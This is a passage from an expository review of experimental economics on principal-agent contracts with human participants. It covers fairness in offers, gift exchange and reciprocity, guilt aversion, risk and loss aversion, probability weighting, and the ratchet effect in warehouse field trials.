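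All twelve principals in the 500-unit treatment opened with the predicted menu, which favoured them most. They switched to a more generous one 55% of the time after a refusal, but only 10% after an acceptance. In the last five rounds, only about a fifth of offers were the predicted menu. Most of these principals seem to have learned to be generous. In the 250-unit treatment, however, one principal offered the most generous menu in all 15 rounds and another always offered the predicted one.

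Cabrales and Charness estimate an average α of 0.09 from the agents' choices, whereas explaining refusals of 40% offers in the ultimatum game requires an α of at least 2. Their individual data suggest instead that a minority of agents care about fairness. In each treatment, three of the twelve high-ability agents refused the predicted menu at least half the time, which under the formula requires an α above 0.21 when refusal paid 500 and above 0.39 when it paid 250. The sample is small, though, and the formula fails for low-ability agents. When refusal paid 250, those with an α above 0.26 should have refused the middle menu, but none of the twelve did so even half the time.

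Cêtre and Lobeck (2023), in *Principal's distributive preferences and the incentivization of agents*, removed the agents' ability to retaliate. In their Paris experiment, each of 113 principals set piece rates for two workers, one of whom produced 60 units per level of effort and the other 40. Some principals earned money from the output, and others received a fixed 20 euros.

The workers did not know that the principal was also paying someone else, or what determined the principal's income. They could not reject the rates, and they had already chosen an effort level for each possible rate. A principal who set equal incomes therefore had no resentment from the workers to avoid.

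Each principal made 16 choices between a more equal contract and a less equal one that usually produced more. In one choice, the equal contract gave each worker 25.5 units of currency on top of a fixed payment, and the unequal one gave the more productive worker 63 and the other 10.5. If the workers acted selfishly, the unequal contract would raise output from 250 to 300, worth 2.50 euros to a principal paid by output. The principals had already stated how much effort they expected at each rate, so Cêtre and Lobeck could check whether principals chose the equal contract because they expected it to raise output.

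Principals on a fixed income and principals paid by output both gave up some output for equality, even though this reduced the second group's own pay. But principals paid by output were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose the unequal contract, after allowing for what they expected each contract to produce. Among principals on a fixed income, 24% chose the more equal contract at least 14 times out of 16, compared with fewer than 9% of those paid by output. About 19% of the principals paid by output always chose the contract that produced more. When the unequal contract offered no extra output, the two groups behaved alike.

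These principals gave up money to be fair, but fewer were willing to do so when the money was their own. They cared about the gap between two workers, though, and someone who dislikes that gap may still be happy to keep most of the surplus. A closer test for contract offers would keep the division between principal and agent but remove the agent's feelings, for instance by having a computer play the agent.

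## How robust is reciprocity between principals and agents?

A principal who makes the average offer in Keser and Willinger's low-cost game, (24, 45), needs some goodwill from the agent to get high effort. Whether the offer makes sense depends on how reliably agents repay generous terms. Economists have mostly studied this through gift exchange, in which a principal pays a high fixed wage and the agent responds with more effort than self-interest calls for.

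### A wage with no strings attached

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, ran the original experiment as an auction in which buyers acted as principals and sellers as agents. Buyers called out prices, and a seller who accepted one then chose the quality of the good, which corresponded to effort. Buyers offered prices well above the market-clearing level, expecting high quality in return, and on average the sellers provided it.

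Many later experiments drop the auction and pair one principal with one agent. In the version that Charness, Frechette and Kagel (2001), in *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?*, used, the principal chooses a wage *w* from 0 to 100, and the agent then chooses an effort level *e* from 0.1 to 1.0. They earn:

- principal: (100 − *w*) × *e*
- agent: *w* − *c*(*e*)

The cost of effort, *c*(*e*), rises from 0 at the lowest level to 4 at 0.4 and 18 at 1.0.

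The agent keeps the wage regardless of effort, so a selfish agent chooses an effort of 0.1. A principal who foresees this pays nothing and earns 10 points, and the agent earns zero. If the principal pays 40 points and the agent responds with an effort of 0.4, the principal earns 24 and the agent earns 36. Both earn more than in the selfish case, although the agent could have kept all 40 points by choosing 0.1.

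In experiments, higher wages usually bring more effort. Charness and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which wages, converted to this scale, averaged 35 and 38 points and effort averaged 0.31 and 0.34. At those averages the principal earns roughly 20 points, twice the selfish prediction.

### One extra page of instructions

Charness and colleagues had planned to study teams, but they found so little gift exchange that they looked for the reason instead. They suspected the cause was a payoff table in the instructions, which most earlier experiments had left out.

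In the experiment, 114 students at Ohio State University played ten periods. Principals met a new agent each period, except for some repeat meetings in one small session, and all wages were written on a blackboard. Everyone received the payoff formulas and the cost of each effort level, and worked through three practice calculations. In half the sessions, the last page of the instructions also listed both players' earnings for every effort level at wages of 0, 10, 20 and so on.

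| | With payoff table | Without payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 33.5 | 39.8 |
| Average effort | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Agents who chose the minimum in at least nine periods | 11 of 30 | 6 of 27 |
| Principal's average profit from wages of 31 to 40 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Principal's average profit from wages of 51 to 60 | 10.2 | 21.4 |
| Principal's average profit from wages above 60 | 5.3 | 15.3 |

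Effort above the minimum was 69% higher without the table. The difference occurred mostly at high wages, so the most profitable wage was about 40 with the table and 60 without it.

Some of the apparent reciprocity may have been misunderstanding that the table cleared up. All the agents had done the practice calculations, so most probably knew that effort cost them money, but they could more easily have missed how little it was worth to a generous principal. An extra step of effort gives the principal 8 points at a wage of 20, 4 points at a wage of 60 and 1 point at a wage of 90. At a wage of 80, an agent who moves from 0.9 to 1.0 gives up 3 points so that the principal can gain 2. An agent who wanted to return a favour might do less after seeing this, which would explain why the table mattered most at high wages.

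The other reading is that the table changed what agents paid attention to. An agent who looks up the row for a wage of 50 and compares the entries may forget that someone chose to pay that wage. Charness and colleagues point out that this alone cannot explain why the difference was concentrated at high wages. The first reading therefore fits the data better, but they did not test either one. One test would be to give some agents a table with only their own earnings, which would draw the same attention to the numbers without revealing what effort was worth to the principal.

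Showing participants the payoffs does not always remove reciprocity. In a study by Hannan, Kagel and Moser, MBA students given a payoff table worked about as hard as participants in the earlier experiments, whereas undergraduates given the same table averaged an effort of only 0.20. Charness and colleagues suspect that work experience explains the difference. Nobody had tested MBA students without the table, so its effect on them is unknown.

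Over the ten periods, effort peaked in periods 5 and 6 and then fell. In the sessions with the table, effort started very low, principals cut wages in periods 2 and 3, and effort then recovered. A fixed taste for reciprocity would not produce this pattern. Agents may have realised that principals would stop offering high wages if nobody responded with high effort.

If so, they overestimated their influence. By the study's estimates, an agent who adds 0.1 to their effort raises their current principal's next wage by about 2.2 points, but a different agent receives it. The other nine principals see the higher wage on the blackboard and raise their own by roughly 0.06 points each in the following period. The extra effort costs the agent at least 1 point. In the last period, when extra effort could no longer influence anyone, higher wages still brought significantly more effort in the sessions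 without the table, but in the sessions with it the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Gratitude and retaliation

In the usual gift-exchange game, a selfish agent chooses the lowest possible effort, so an agent who makes a mistake can only choose too much effort, which looks like a gift. Engelmann and Ortmann (2002) made this objection in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange* and designed a game in which a selfish agent chooses an intermediate effort level.

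Agents chose an effort from 1.0 to 3.0, and their pay was the wage times a factor that rose from 1 at the lowest effort to 1.5 at an effort of 2.0, then stayed at 1.5 for higher efforts. A selfish agent chooses 1.8 at wages between 20 and 30, and 2.0 at any higher wage. The theory predicts a wage of 20 or 21 and an effort of 1.8. Agents could now err by choosing too much or too little effort, with more room above the selfish choice than below it.

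The 156 participants in Berlin and Zurich played six periods, each with a different partner. Agents could reject the wage, which left both players with nothing. Across all treatments, agents chose the selfish best reply in 60% of decisions, higher effort in 10% and lower effort in 22%, and they rejected the wage in the remaining 8%. Random mistakes would have put more choices above the best reply than below it, so the pattern suggests retaliation. On average, rejected wages were less than half as high as accepted ones.

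Agents could retaliate cheaply. At a wage of 21, an agent who chose an effort of 1.0 instead of 1.8 gave up 2.4 points and cost the principal at least 31.6. Rewarding the principal was also fairly cheap, but few agents did it, even though raising effort from 2.0 to 2.2 cost the agent 3 points and gave the principal at least 10. Principals had to raise the wage by about 20 points to get one step of effort beyond the selfish choice. At an effort of 2.0 or more, that raise adds 30 points to the agent's pay in return for extra effort worth 10 to 16. In the treatments where effort was worth less, the most profitable wage was only slightly above the predicted one.

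Engelmann and Ortmann also ran a treatment in which the selfish choice was 1.2, close to the minimum as in the usual game. Gift exchange was still rare. Agents accepted a wage 56 times, choosing 1.2 or an equally profitable effort in 49 of those cases and a higher effort in the other 7. The position of the selfish choice therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation. Engelmann and Ortmann suggest the calculator on each participant's screen as another possible cause. Principals tried an average of 17 combinations in each period when they used it, so these participants may have had an even clearer view of the payoffs than those with a printed table.

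### Who is richer when the agent chooses

Gift exchange is common in laboratory experiments but inconsistent outside them. Kessler (2013) notes in *When Will There Be Gift Exchange?* that laboratory agents are usually richer than the principal when they choose their effort. In Fehr and colleagues' 1993 experiment, an agent who received the average price of 72 had 46 points before choosing, while the principal stood to earn 5.4 if quality was at its lowest. Employees who get a surprise raise from a university library or a company are not usually richer than their employer, and their extra effort may be worth little to it.

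Kessler varied both conditions in an experiment with 88 students. The principal chose a wage of 0, 5 or 10 units, and the agent received four times that amount. A random draw then determined whether the principal got 60 extra units, enough to make the principal richer than the agent at any wage. It also determined whether each unit of effort gave the principal one unit or four. The agent then chose an effort from 0 to 10, paying one unit for each unit of effort. Because the draw came after the wage, a given wage was equally generous in all four combinations. The estimates below come from Kessler's regression, and the last column multiplies extra effort by its value to the principal.

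| Condition when the agent chose | Extra effort per extra unit of wage | What the principal gets back |
|---|---|---|
| principal poorer, effort worth four | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| principal richer, effort worth four | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| principal poorer, effort worth one | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| principal richer, effort worth one | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Generous wages paid for themselves only when the principal was poor and effort was valuable, as in most laboratory versions of the game. Agents responded about 70% less to wages when the principal was wealthy. The value of effort hardly changed how much effort a higher wage bought on average, although agents were slightly less likely to give any effort when its value was low.

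The hidden-action games in earlier sections usually give the principal a higher payoff than the agent. Under (24, 45) with high effort, for example, the principal expects 49 points and the agent 21. On Kessler's evidence, agents should reciprocate less in these games than in the standard gift-exchange game.

### Reciprocity or reputation?

When the same two people meet again, an agent can have selfish reasons to reward or punish. Cochard and Willinger (2005), in *Fair Offers in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship with Hidden Actions*, studied this in a game where the agent could reject the principal's payments or accept them and choose high or low effort. Some principals kept the same agent throughout, and others met changing agents. Both groups offered higher payments than predicted, and fixed partners offered the most. Agents also rejected unequal offers in early rounds to get better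 ones later.

Suppose an agent in the low-cost game rejects (10, 35), which would have paid 10 points on average. If the principal responds by offering 4 points more in every later round, the agent makes up the loss after three rounds, so rejecting is profitable with seven rounds left. In the last round, rejecting can't lead to better offers, so only an agent who objects to the offer itself would still reject it.

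The timing of rejections can distinguish reputation from reciprocity, and the two experiments that allow the comparison give different results. Early rejections in Cochard and Willinger's game look like bargaining, whereas low-ability agents in Cabrales and Charness's team experiment still rejected the predicted menu in the final round, when they had no future offers to influence. Principals also paid more than predicted when their partners changed, so reputation cannot be the only reason for generous offers.

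### Promises and guilt

An agent may also work hard to avoid letting the principal down, whether or not the wage was generous. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in a hidden-action experiment published in 2006. They fixed the contract, so the principal could not make a generous or mean offer. The principal could stay out, leaving both players with 5 dollars, or pay the agent 14 dollars. Low effort left the principal with nothing. High effort cost the agent 4 dollars and gave the principal a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars. A principal who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the agent had shirked or been unlucky.

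A selfish agent shirks, so the theory predicts that the principal stays out. Without messages, 44% of agents chose high effort. When agents could write to the principal beforehand, many promised to work hard, and the share choosing high effort rose to 67%. The share of principals who entered rose from 56% to 74%.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this with guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expect. In a simple version, the agent's utility is their earnings minus *g* times the principal's expected disappointment, where *g* measures how much the agent minds disappointing the principal. High effort is worth 10 dollars to the principal on average. If the agent thinks the principal puts a probability of *q* on high effort, shirking is worth 14 − 10*gq* to the agent and working hard is worth 10, so the agent works hard if 10*gq* is greater than 4. With a *g* of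 0.5, *q* must be above 80%. A promise can persuade the principal to expect high effort, and the agent knows this, so shirking after a promise is more uncomfortable.

Agents who worked hard tended to believe that principals expected it, as the theory implies. But people who intend to work hard may assume that others expect it of them, and some people dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Messages raised effort while the wage stayed the same, so something other than repaying a generous wage can make agents work harder than is in their own interest.

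### When luck obscures the gift

Guilt does not depend on being caught, so it could survive even when the principal cannot see how hard the agent worked. But in most gift-exchange games, the principal can work out the effort from the result. *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks* (Rubin and Sheremeta, 2015) added luck to a three-stage version with 216 students. The principal offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. The agent chose an effort from 0 to 14, and the principal could then reward or fine the agent, paying 1 point for every 10 points added to or taken from the agent's pay. In two of the three treatments, the computer added a random number between −2 and 2 to the effort before it reached the principal.

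Average effort fell from 6.40 to 4.69 when luck also affected the result. The drop was the same whether principals saw only the result or saw the effort and the random number separately, which suggests that hidden effort was not the main cause. Principals who could see everything still held agents partly responsible for luck. When agents worked less than the principal had asked, the average fine was 11.1 points after bad luck and 3.2 after good luck.

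Luck also weakened the link between effort and reward. Each extra unit of effort raised the agent's reward by about 3.8 points without luck and 2.3 points with visible luck. Each unit also cost more than the last, with the fourth costing 3.5 points and the fifth 4.5. A selfish agent who knew these averages would have chosen an effort of 4 without luck and 2 with it. Actual effort was two to three units higher in both cases. On this rough calculation, effort fell because incentives weakened, and the extra effort that looks like goodwill hardly changed.

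Kerschbamer and Oexl (2021) report in *The effect of random shocks on reciprocal behavior in dynamic principal-agent settings* that Davis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and confirmed the result. Kerschbamer and Oexl then ran almost the same game with 288 participants in Innsbruck and varied how long pairs stayed together.

| Length of the pairing | Average effort without luck | Average effort with hidden luck |
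|---|---|---|
| one period | 5.81 | 4.20 |
| five periods | 5.46 | 5.56 |

Luck reduced effort only in the one-period pairs. Over five periods, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so a principal can judge the agent more fairly. Kerschbamer and Oexl tested whether this was enough in extra sessions where one contract applied for all five periods. Luck then reduced effort as much as in the one-period pairs. Principals apparently needed both the longer record and the chance to change the terms in response to it.

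### Generous pay that depends on results

We can learn little from the experiments so far about contracts in which the wage depends on the result, as in most of the hidden-action games. Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2020), in *Inter-firm social dilemmas with agency risk*, compared the two kinds of pay when effort was hidden and results were random. The 184 participants were students, and principals and agents stayed together for 15 periods. The agent chose an effort level from 0 to 10, and each level cost 1 point. Raising effort from 0 to 10 cut the risk of an accident from 90% to 13%. Every accident cost the principal and each of three other principals in the same group 15 points.

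In one treatment, principals paid a fixed wage and could add a voluntary bonus afterwards. In another, the wage depended on whether there was an accident, and in a third, principals could use both. The middle columns below use average payments in periods 5 to 14 to show the extra pay for avoiding an accident and the effort a selfish agent would choose for that amount.

| Form of pay | Extra pay without an accident | Selfish agent's effort | Average effort |
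|---|---|---|---|
| fixed wage and bonus | 3.4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| wage that depends on the result | 6.4 | 1 | 2.9 |
| wage that depends on the result, and bonus | 10.0 | 2 | 3.9 |

Under all three forms of pay, agents worked about two levels harder than the average incentive would justify. This looks like gift exchange and suggests that goodwill survives when pay depends on results. However, the selfish choice is close to the bottom of the scale, so mistakes would also raise the average, an objection Engelmann and Ortmann raised about the usual game. Agents may also have worked harder to earn bonuses in later periods. Agents did tend to work harder when fixed wages were higher, but they still chose zero effort 23% of the time under fixed wages and 29% of the time under result-based wages without a bonus.

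Principals in this experiment again gave agents some insurance. With result-based wages alone, the theory predicts a payment of 0 after an accident and 3 otherwise, but principals offered an average of 4.0 and 10.4. Like the payment after the low gain in Keser and Willinger's game, the 4.0 weakened the incentive to work. When principals could also pay a bonus, they cut the payment after an accident to 1.6 and still got more effort. The option of being generous later may have made it easier to offer a contract with stronger incentives at the start.

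How much of this applies to the low-cost game depends on what reciprocity would cost the agent. An agent gives up 7 points by working hard under a flat wage of 20, but only 0.7 under (24, 45). Even weak or uncommon goodwill could sway an agent who is nearly indifferent, which may be why Anderhub and colleagues found that generous terms shifted effort a little even though most agents followed their own interest. But retaliation is at least as easy in this game, since rejecting (0, 25) costs a selfish agent nothing, and Engelmann and Ortmann's agents punished low wages far more readily than they rewarded high ones. For a principal who expects similar agents, avoiding a rejection is a better reason to pay more than 25 after the high gain than hoping for gratitude.

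## Do risk and loss aversion explain the offers?

A hard-working agent breaks even on average under the contract (0, 25) in Keser and Willinger's low-cost game, usually gaining 5 points but sometimes losing 20. An agent who dislikes risk refuses this contract. A selfish principal who expects this refusal offers higher pay, even if both players calculate perfectly.

### The price of a possible loss

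Economists describe risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra point adds less satisfaction than the one before. A common choice is

u(*x*) = (1 − exp(−*rx*)) ÷ *r*

where *x* is the agent's profit after the cost of effort and *r* measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. If *r* is 0.02, gaining 5 points is worth 4.76 and losing 20 is worth −24.59. High effort under (0, 25) is therefore worth

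0.8 × 4.76 − 0.2 × 24.59 = −1.11

Refusing is worth zero, so the agent refuses. Adding 1.1 points to both payments would make the agent willing to sign.

The principal can insure the agent by moving money from the lucky result to the unlucky one, and the agent then accepts slightly lower average pay. This also narrows the gap between the payments and weakens the incentive to work, so the principal stops when the incentive constraint only just holds. The table shows the outcome of this trade-off for agents with different attitudes to risk.

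| Agent's *r* | Would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 20 points | Cheapest contract that brings high effort | Average pay | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 25 (one of several) | 20 | 70 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 25.3 | 20.9 | 69.1 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 5.0 / 26.6 | 22.2 | 67.8 |
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 6.9 / 31.3 | 26.4 | 63.6 |

If the agent is even a little more cautious than the one in the last row, the principal earns more by paying a flat 13 and accepting low effort. With this utility function, the best contract that motivates the agent therefore never pays much more than 7 points after the low gain. Keser and Willinger's principals offered about 24 on average.

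### Losses that count double

Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. A smooth utility curve is almost straight over small amounts, so it predicts little caution about small gambles. Loss aversion puts a kink in the curve where gains turn into losses, which predicts caution at any stakes.

Suppose an agent counts each lost point as two. High effort under (0, 25) is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 × 0.2 × 20 = −4, so the agent refuses. Each point the principal adds to the payment after the low gain reduces the agent's loss, so the agent values it as two. This gives even a selfish principal a reason to cover part of the agent's costs.

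Loss aversion does not give the principal a reason to cover all of the agent's losses. Shirking raises the chance of the low gain from 20% to 50%, so the threat of a loss also motivates the agent. The cheapest contract that brings high effort from this agent is (6, 27), which still leaves a loss of 14 points after the low gain. If losses count triple, the cheapest such contract is about (7.6, 29.3). If they count more than about four and a half times as much as gains, the principal does better with the flat payment of 13.

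The principals in Keser and Willinger's experiments protected agents from losses more than loss-averse agents would require. Principals who do not know how much agents dislike losses may add a safety margin.

### Experiments that change the risk

If principals insure agents against risk, they should weaken incentives when luck has more influence on output. Field data offer little support for this prediction. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the 'tenuous trade-off' between risk and incentives in organizations*, cite a review in which only four of 26 studies found the predicted relationship. They tested the prediction in the laboratory because real jobs differ in many ways besides risk.

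In their experiment, 360 students played as employers and employees and were randomly rematched. The employer offered a fixed wage of at least 50 units, worth 2 pence each, and a piece rate for each unit of output. The employee chose an effort *e* from 5 to 10 at a cost of *e*². In one treatment, output equalled effort. In another, a random number with an average of zero changed the output that determined the employee's pay, and the experimenters insured the employer against this risk. In a third, both sides bore the risk.

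| | No risk | Employee bears risk | Both bear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average piece rate | 16.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Average fixed wage | 69.9 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Average effort | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Principals cut the piece rate by 13% when only the agent bore the risk. Fixed wages rose and effort fell, but both changes were small enough that chance could explain them. Among contracts with the same terms, agents worked equally hard with and without risk, as theory predicts. The random number adds the same gamble whatever effort the agent chooses.

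The size of the predicted cut is less certain than its direction, and Chowdhury and Karakostas advise caution about their exact predictions. With these parameters, the best piece rate under risk is 50 ÷ (1 + 5*r*). They set *r* at 0.549, the average they estimated from participants' choices between lotteries, which gives a piece rate of 13.35, compared with 20 without risk. But an agent with an *r* of 0.549 per unit of laboratory money would pay over 17 pence to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 20 pence. If the figure is per pound instead, the formula gives about 47. Theory would then predict no cut, because a piece rate of 20 already induces maximum effort.

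They also conclude that principals projected their own attitude to risk onto agents, so that more cautious principals offered lower piece rates. Their estimates support this only weakly. The link appears when the treatments with no risk and with shared risk are combined. Where only the agent bore the risk, and projection should matter most, the estimated link with the lottery measure has the opposite sign.

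*Revisiting the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2015) reports a similar comparison using a real task, adding up numbers. Principals also raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when output was noisier, but agents produced substantially more in the noisy treatment despite weaker incentives. Corgnet and Hernán-González attribute this to loss aversion. An agent who wants to reach a certain level of earnings can work harder to guard against bad luck. In Chowdhury and Karakostas's game, each extra unit of effort costs the agent money, so working harder is a poor way to avoid a monetary loss.

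Principals in both experiments responded only slightly to risk. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, put the earlier cut in the piece rate at 8.1%. They then removed the principal and asked 237 participants for the lowest fixed pay at which they would accept various risky contracts instead of a sure 10 euros. One contract paid 2.80 or 7.00 euros with equal chances, on top of the fixed pay. A participant who cared only about the average would ask for 5.10 euros in fixed pay. With no principal to profit from the contract, a participant who asked for more could not be objecting to an unfair split. Participants demanded more fixed pay when the random part grew, even some who were risk-seeking overall. Agents can therefore want insurance without any concern for fairness.

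Whether agents want weaker incentives may depend on what they count as a loss. In *Reference Points and the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives* (Dohmen, Non and Stolp, 2021), participants chose their own mix of fixed pay and piece rate for a typing task. More risk-averse participants chose lower piece rates, as theory predicts, but adding risk did not lower the average piece rate chosen. When output became riskier, productive workers chose lower piece rates and slow workers chose higher ones, perhaps because slow workers could reach an earnings target only with a lucky draw.

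In a second experiment to test this, participants learned of a fixed payment they had just missed by chance. Risk led them to choose lower piece rates when the payment was small. They tended to choose higher ones when it was large, though this difference was not statistically significant. An agent who compares (24, 45) with breaking even sees only gains, but one who compares it with half of the principal's return may see a loss in every outcome and place less value on insurance.

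### A one-in-ten chance that feels larger

People can also respond wrongly to a risky contract because they misjudge the odds. González-Jiménez (2024), in *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities*, tested this with 172 students who added two-digit numbers in ten four-minute rounds. One group earned 25 cents for every correct sum. The others earned a higher rate, but only for one, three or five rounds that the computer picked at the end, which kept expected pay about the same.

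| Rounds that counted | Euros per correct sum | Average number of correct sums | Euros per sum as weighted by the average participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 0.25 | 81.4 | 0.25 |
| one | 2.50 | 98.1 | 0.63 |
| three | 0.85 | 87.9 | 0.31 |
| five | 0.50 | 83.8 | 0.24 |

Paying for one round in ten raised output by 21% over the ordinary piece rate. The other two schemes had no clear effect. According to standard theory, none of the three should help, since they add risk for the agent and give nothing in return.

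The last column may explain why one scheme worked. Participants also chose between lotteries, and González-Jiménez used these choices to estimate how much weight they gave to different probabilities. On average, they treated a 10% chance like a 25% chance, a 30% chance like 36% and a 50% chance like 48%. A 10% chance of receiving 2.50 euros therefore felt as if it were worth about 63 cents.

The evidence suggests that this came from a limit on how well people judge probabilities rather than from a taste for gambling. Someone who enjoyed risk should also have worked harder for a 30% or 50% chance of payment, and participants didn't. Three-quarters of them had linear utility, which implies no liking or dislike for risk in itself. González-Jiménez also separates two ways of distorting probabilities. Optimists overrate their chance of a good result whatever the odds, while likelihood-insensitive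 people distinguish too little between probabilities and so pull them all towards the middle. The participants were insensitive and, on average, slightly pessimistic. The one-round scheme raised output by about 29 sums among those who gave small probabilities extra weight compared with middling ones. Among the rest, the increase was about 6, which could be chance.

The participants could not refuse the scheme, so the experiment does not show that they would have signed up for it. González-Jiménez describes such contracts as exploitative because they work by leading agents to overestimate the return on their effort.

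In the low-cost game, the same insensitivity would make it harder to motivate the agent. If an agent shared the average participant's weights, an 80% chance would feel like 65% and a 50% chance like 48%. High effort would then seem to raise the chance of the larger payment by 17 percentage points instead of 30, and the gap between the payments would have to be 41 points instead of 23.33. That gap would leave the principal with 57 points, less than the 62 from paying a flat 13. But Keser and Willinger's agents tended to choose the effort with the higher expected payoff, which suggests that they did not misjudge the odds that badly.

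### How much of the gap is left

The average low-cost offer of (24, 45) pays a hard-working agent about 21 points more than theory predicts. An agent with an *r* of 0.05 requires 2.2 of those points, one who counts losses double requires 2.8, and the most cautious agent in the first table requires 6.4. Risk and loss aversion might therefore explain between a tenth and a third of the extra pay, but the upper figure assumes an agent who would pay 13 points to avoid a fair bet of 20.

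Agents risk-averse enough to need much extra pay are probably rare at laboratory stakes. González-Jiménez's average utility curve was almost exactly straight. Corgnet and colleagues classified 81% of their participants as having concave utility, but they counted everyone with an estimated *r* above zero, and someone whose utility is only slightly concave needs little extra pay.

Principals also pay extra when agents face no risk. In Chowdhury and Karakostas's experiment, the average fixed wage was about 20 units above the minimum even when output depended only on effort. Making the agent's pay risky added about 3 units. Agents accepted about 97% of offers in every treatment, so principals were not under pressure to raise wages to avoid refusals.

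Insurance is most useful for explaining the payment after the low gain, which random mistakes could not explain. However, the risk-averse version of standard theory predicted the low-cost offers only slightly better than chance.

Risk and loss aversion also do not explain the many offers that failed the incentive constraint. With the utility function above, a gap of less than about 21.5 points between the payments does not induce high effort at any value of *r*, and loss aversion cannot reduce the required gap once both payments cover the agent's costs. A principal who decides that high effort is too expensive should pay a flat wage, which insures the agent fully. Under (20, 32), for example, a selfish agent chooses low effort and still bears risk, while a flat wage of 26 would cost the principal the same on average and remove the risk.

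## Do agents understand the incentives they are offered?

A principal who pays more for a better result relies on the agent to see that high effort is worthwhile. The agent may misread the contract, for example by mistaking one that pays 0 for the worse result and 25 for the better one for a flat wage of 25. An agent who reads the contract correctly can still miscalculate which effort level is best. And an agent who correctly calculates the best effort under the current contract can ignore how that effort will affect the terms of later contracts.

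Keser and Willinger's agents tended to choose the effort with the higher expected payoff, so most of them could handle two payments and two effort levels. Pay at work is often more complicated, and jobs last longer. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) studied such a case in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, using online experiments and field experiments in a warehouse. Most of the workers overlooked a feature of their pay that gave them a reason to slow down, so they worked harder than was in their own interest.

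### How a rising target discourages work

Economists call this reason to slow down the ratchet effect. The name goes back to Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet factories.

Suppose a worker sorts parcels for two days and can work slowly or fast each day. Working slowly produces 80 parcels a day at an effort cost of 30 points, and working fast produces 100 at a cost of 45. The daily bonus is 100 points times the number of parcels sorted that day, divided by a target. The target is 100 on the first day. On the second day, it is the average of 100 and the number of parcels the worker sorted on the first day.

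The answer again comes from working backwards. The worker goes fast on the second day, whatever the target, because nothing follows it. The first day's speed determines how much the second day pays.

| Speed on the first day | Bonus minus effort, first day | Target on the second day | Bonus minus effort, second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 55 | 100 | 55 | 110 |
| slow | 50 | 90 | 66.1 | 116.1 |

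A worker who looks only at the first day goes fast, because 55 is more than 50. One who looks ahead goes slowly and ends up 6.1 points better off. If each parcel is worth 1.5 points to the firm, the firm loses 21.1 points from the slow first day, so the worker and the firm together lose 15.

The ratchet is a problem of hidden information because the worker knows how fast they can comfortably work, while the firm has to infer it from their output. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a theoretical paper, points out that workers will be reluctant to reveal their ability if they expect doing so to bring more work or lower pay, especially if they cannot credibly threaten to leave.

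### Two trials in a warehouse

The firm in the field experiments employs people to collect products for online orders. It first paid them only an hourly wage, then added a weekly bonus based on how fast each person worked compared with a fixed target for each task. Output rose by about 12.5% relative to another of the firm's warehouses, where pay did not change. These workers understood that working faster earned them more.

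The firm also wanted to update the targets using workers' recent speed, since new machinery, software and products kept changing how hard each task was. That would create a ratchet, so the researchers ran two trials to see how workers would respond. In the main trial, 1,294 newly hired workers all had the same targets in weeks 4 to 6. A random 631 of them knew that their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be the average of their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the speed of experienced workers. The other 663 knew that their speed would not affect their targets for those weeks.

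The workers who faced the ratchet were 0.1% slower, with a margin of error from 1.2% slower to 1.0% faster. Abeler and colleagues used the response to the fixed-target bonus to estimate that workers who recognised the ratchet should have slowed down by at least 5%, and by about 70% using the labour-supply estimates they find most reasonable.

The 70% is hard to take literally. The bonus was zero below a minimum weekly output, so in the model a worker who falls below that minimum may as well slow right down. Few real employees would dare to do that. The firm did not dismiss people for being slow, but new workers may not have trusted that. If workers would never slow down by more than 20%, the minimum predicted response falls to 2.3%, which is still outside the margin of error.

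An earlier trial had given workers more time to learn. For ten months, the average speed of 573 workers set the next month's targets for everyone, including 874 workers whose own speed did not count. The 573 were about 1.0% slower than the 874, a marginally significant difference. This small difference is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because someone who shares control of a target with a hundred others has almost no selfish reason to slow down. But even where only about five people set the target, the difference was only about 2%.

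### The same ratchet in plain sight

After the ten-month trial, 430 of the firm's workers took part in an online experiment where they earned money by clicking a button as often as they could in 90-second rounds. Outside researchers ran the experiment and promised not to show the firm anyone's responses, so neither fear of dismissal nor loyalty to the employer could explain a weak response to the incentives.

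One group had a complicated contract modelled on the warehouse scheme. The target was 300 clicks in the first round. In the second, it was the average of the worker's first-round clicks and a random number close to 300. Another group had a simple contract in which the target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted the first round's earnings from the second's, so clicking in the first round earned nothing overall. Both groups then played two more rounds under the same rules.

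Workers without a ratchet clicked about 472 times per round by the end. Under the simple contract, workers averaged 338 clicks in the rounds where it paid to hold back. This is very close to the theory's prediction that they would click about as often as workers with no piece rate, who clicked 347 times. Under the complicated contract they averaged 441, although the model predicts at most about 400. In the 2023 version of the study, when researchers asked for the best way to earn the most money, 44% of workers with the simple contract mentioned a reason to hold back, compared with 19% of those with the complicated one.

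The two contracts differed in their incentives as well as their clarity. By a rough calculation, an extra first-round click reduced second-round pay by as much as it had earned under the simple contract, but by only about half as much under the complicated one. So even workers who understood both contracts perfectly would have clicked more under the complicated one. Better evidence of misunderstanding is that workers clicked close to the best amount under the simple contract and well above it under the complicated one.

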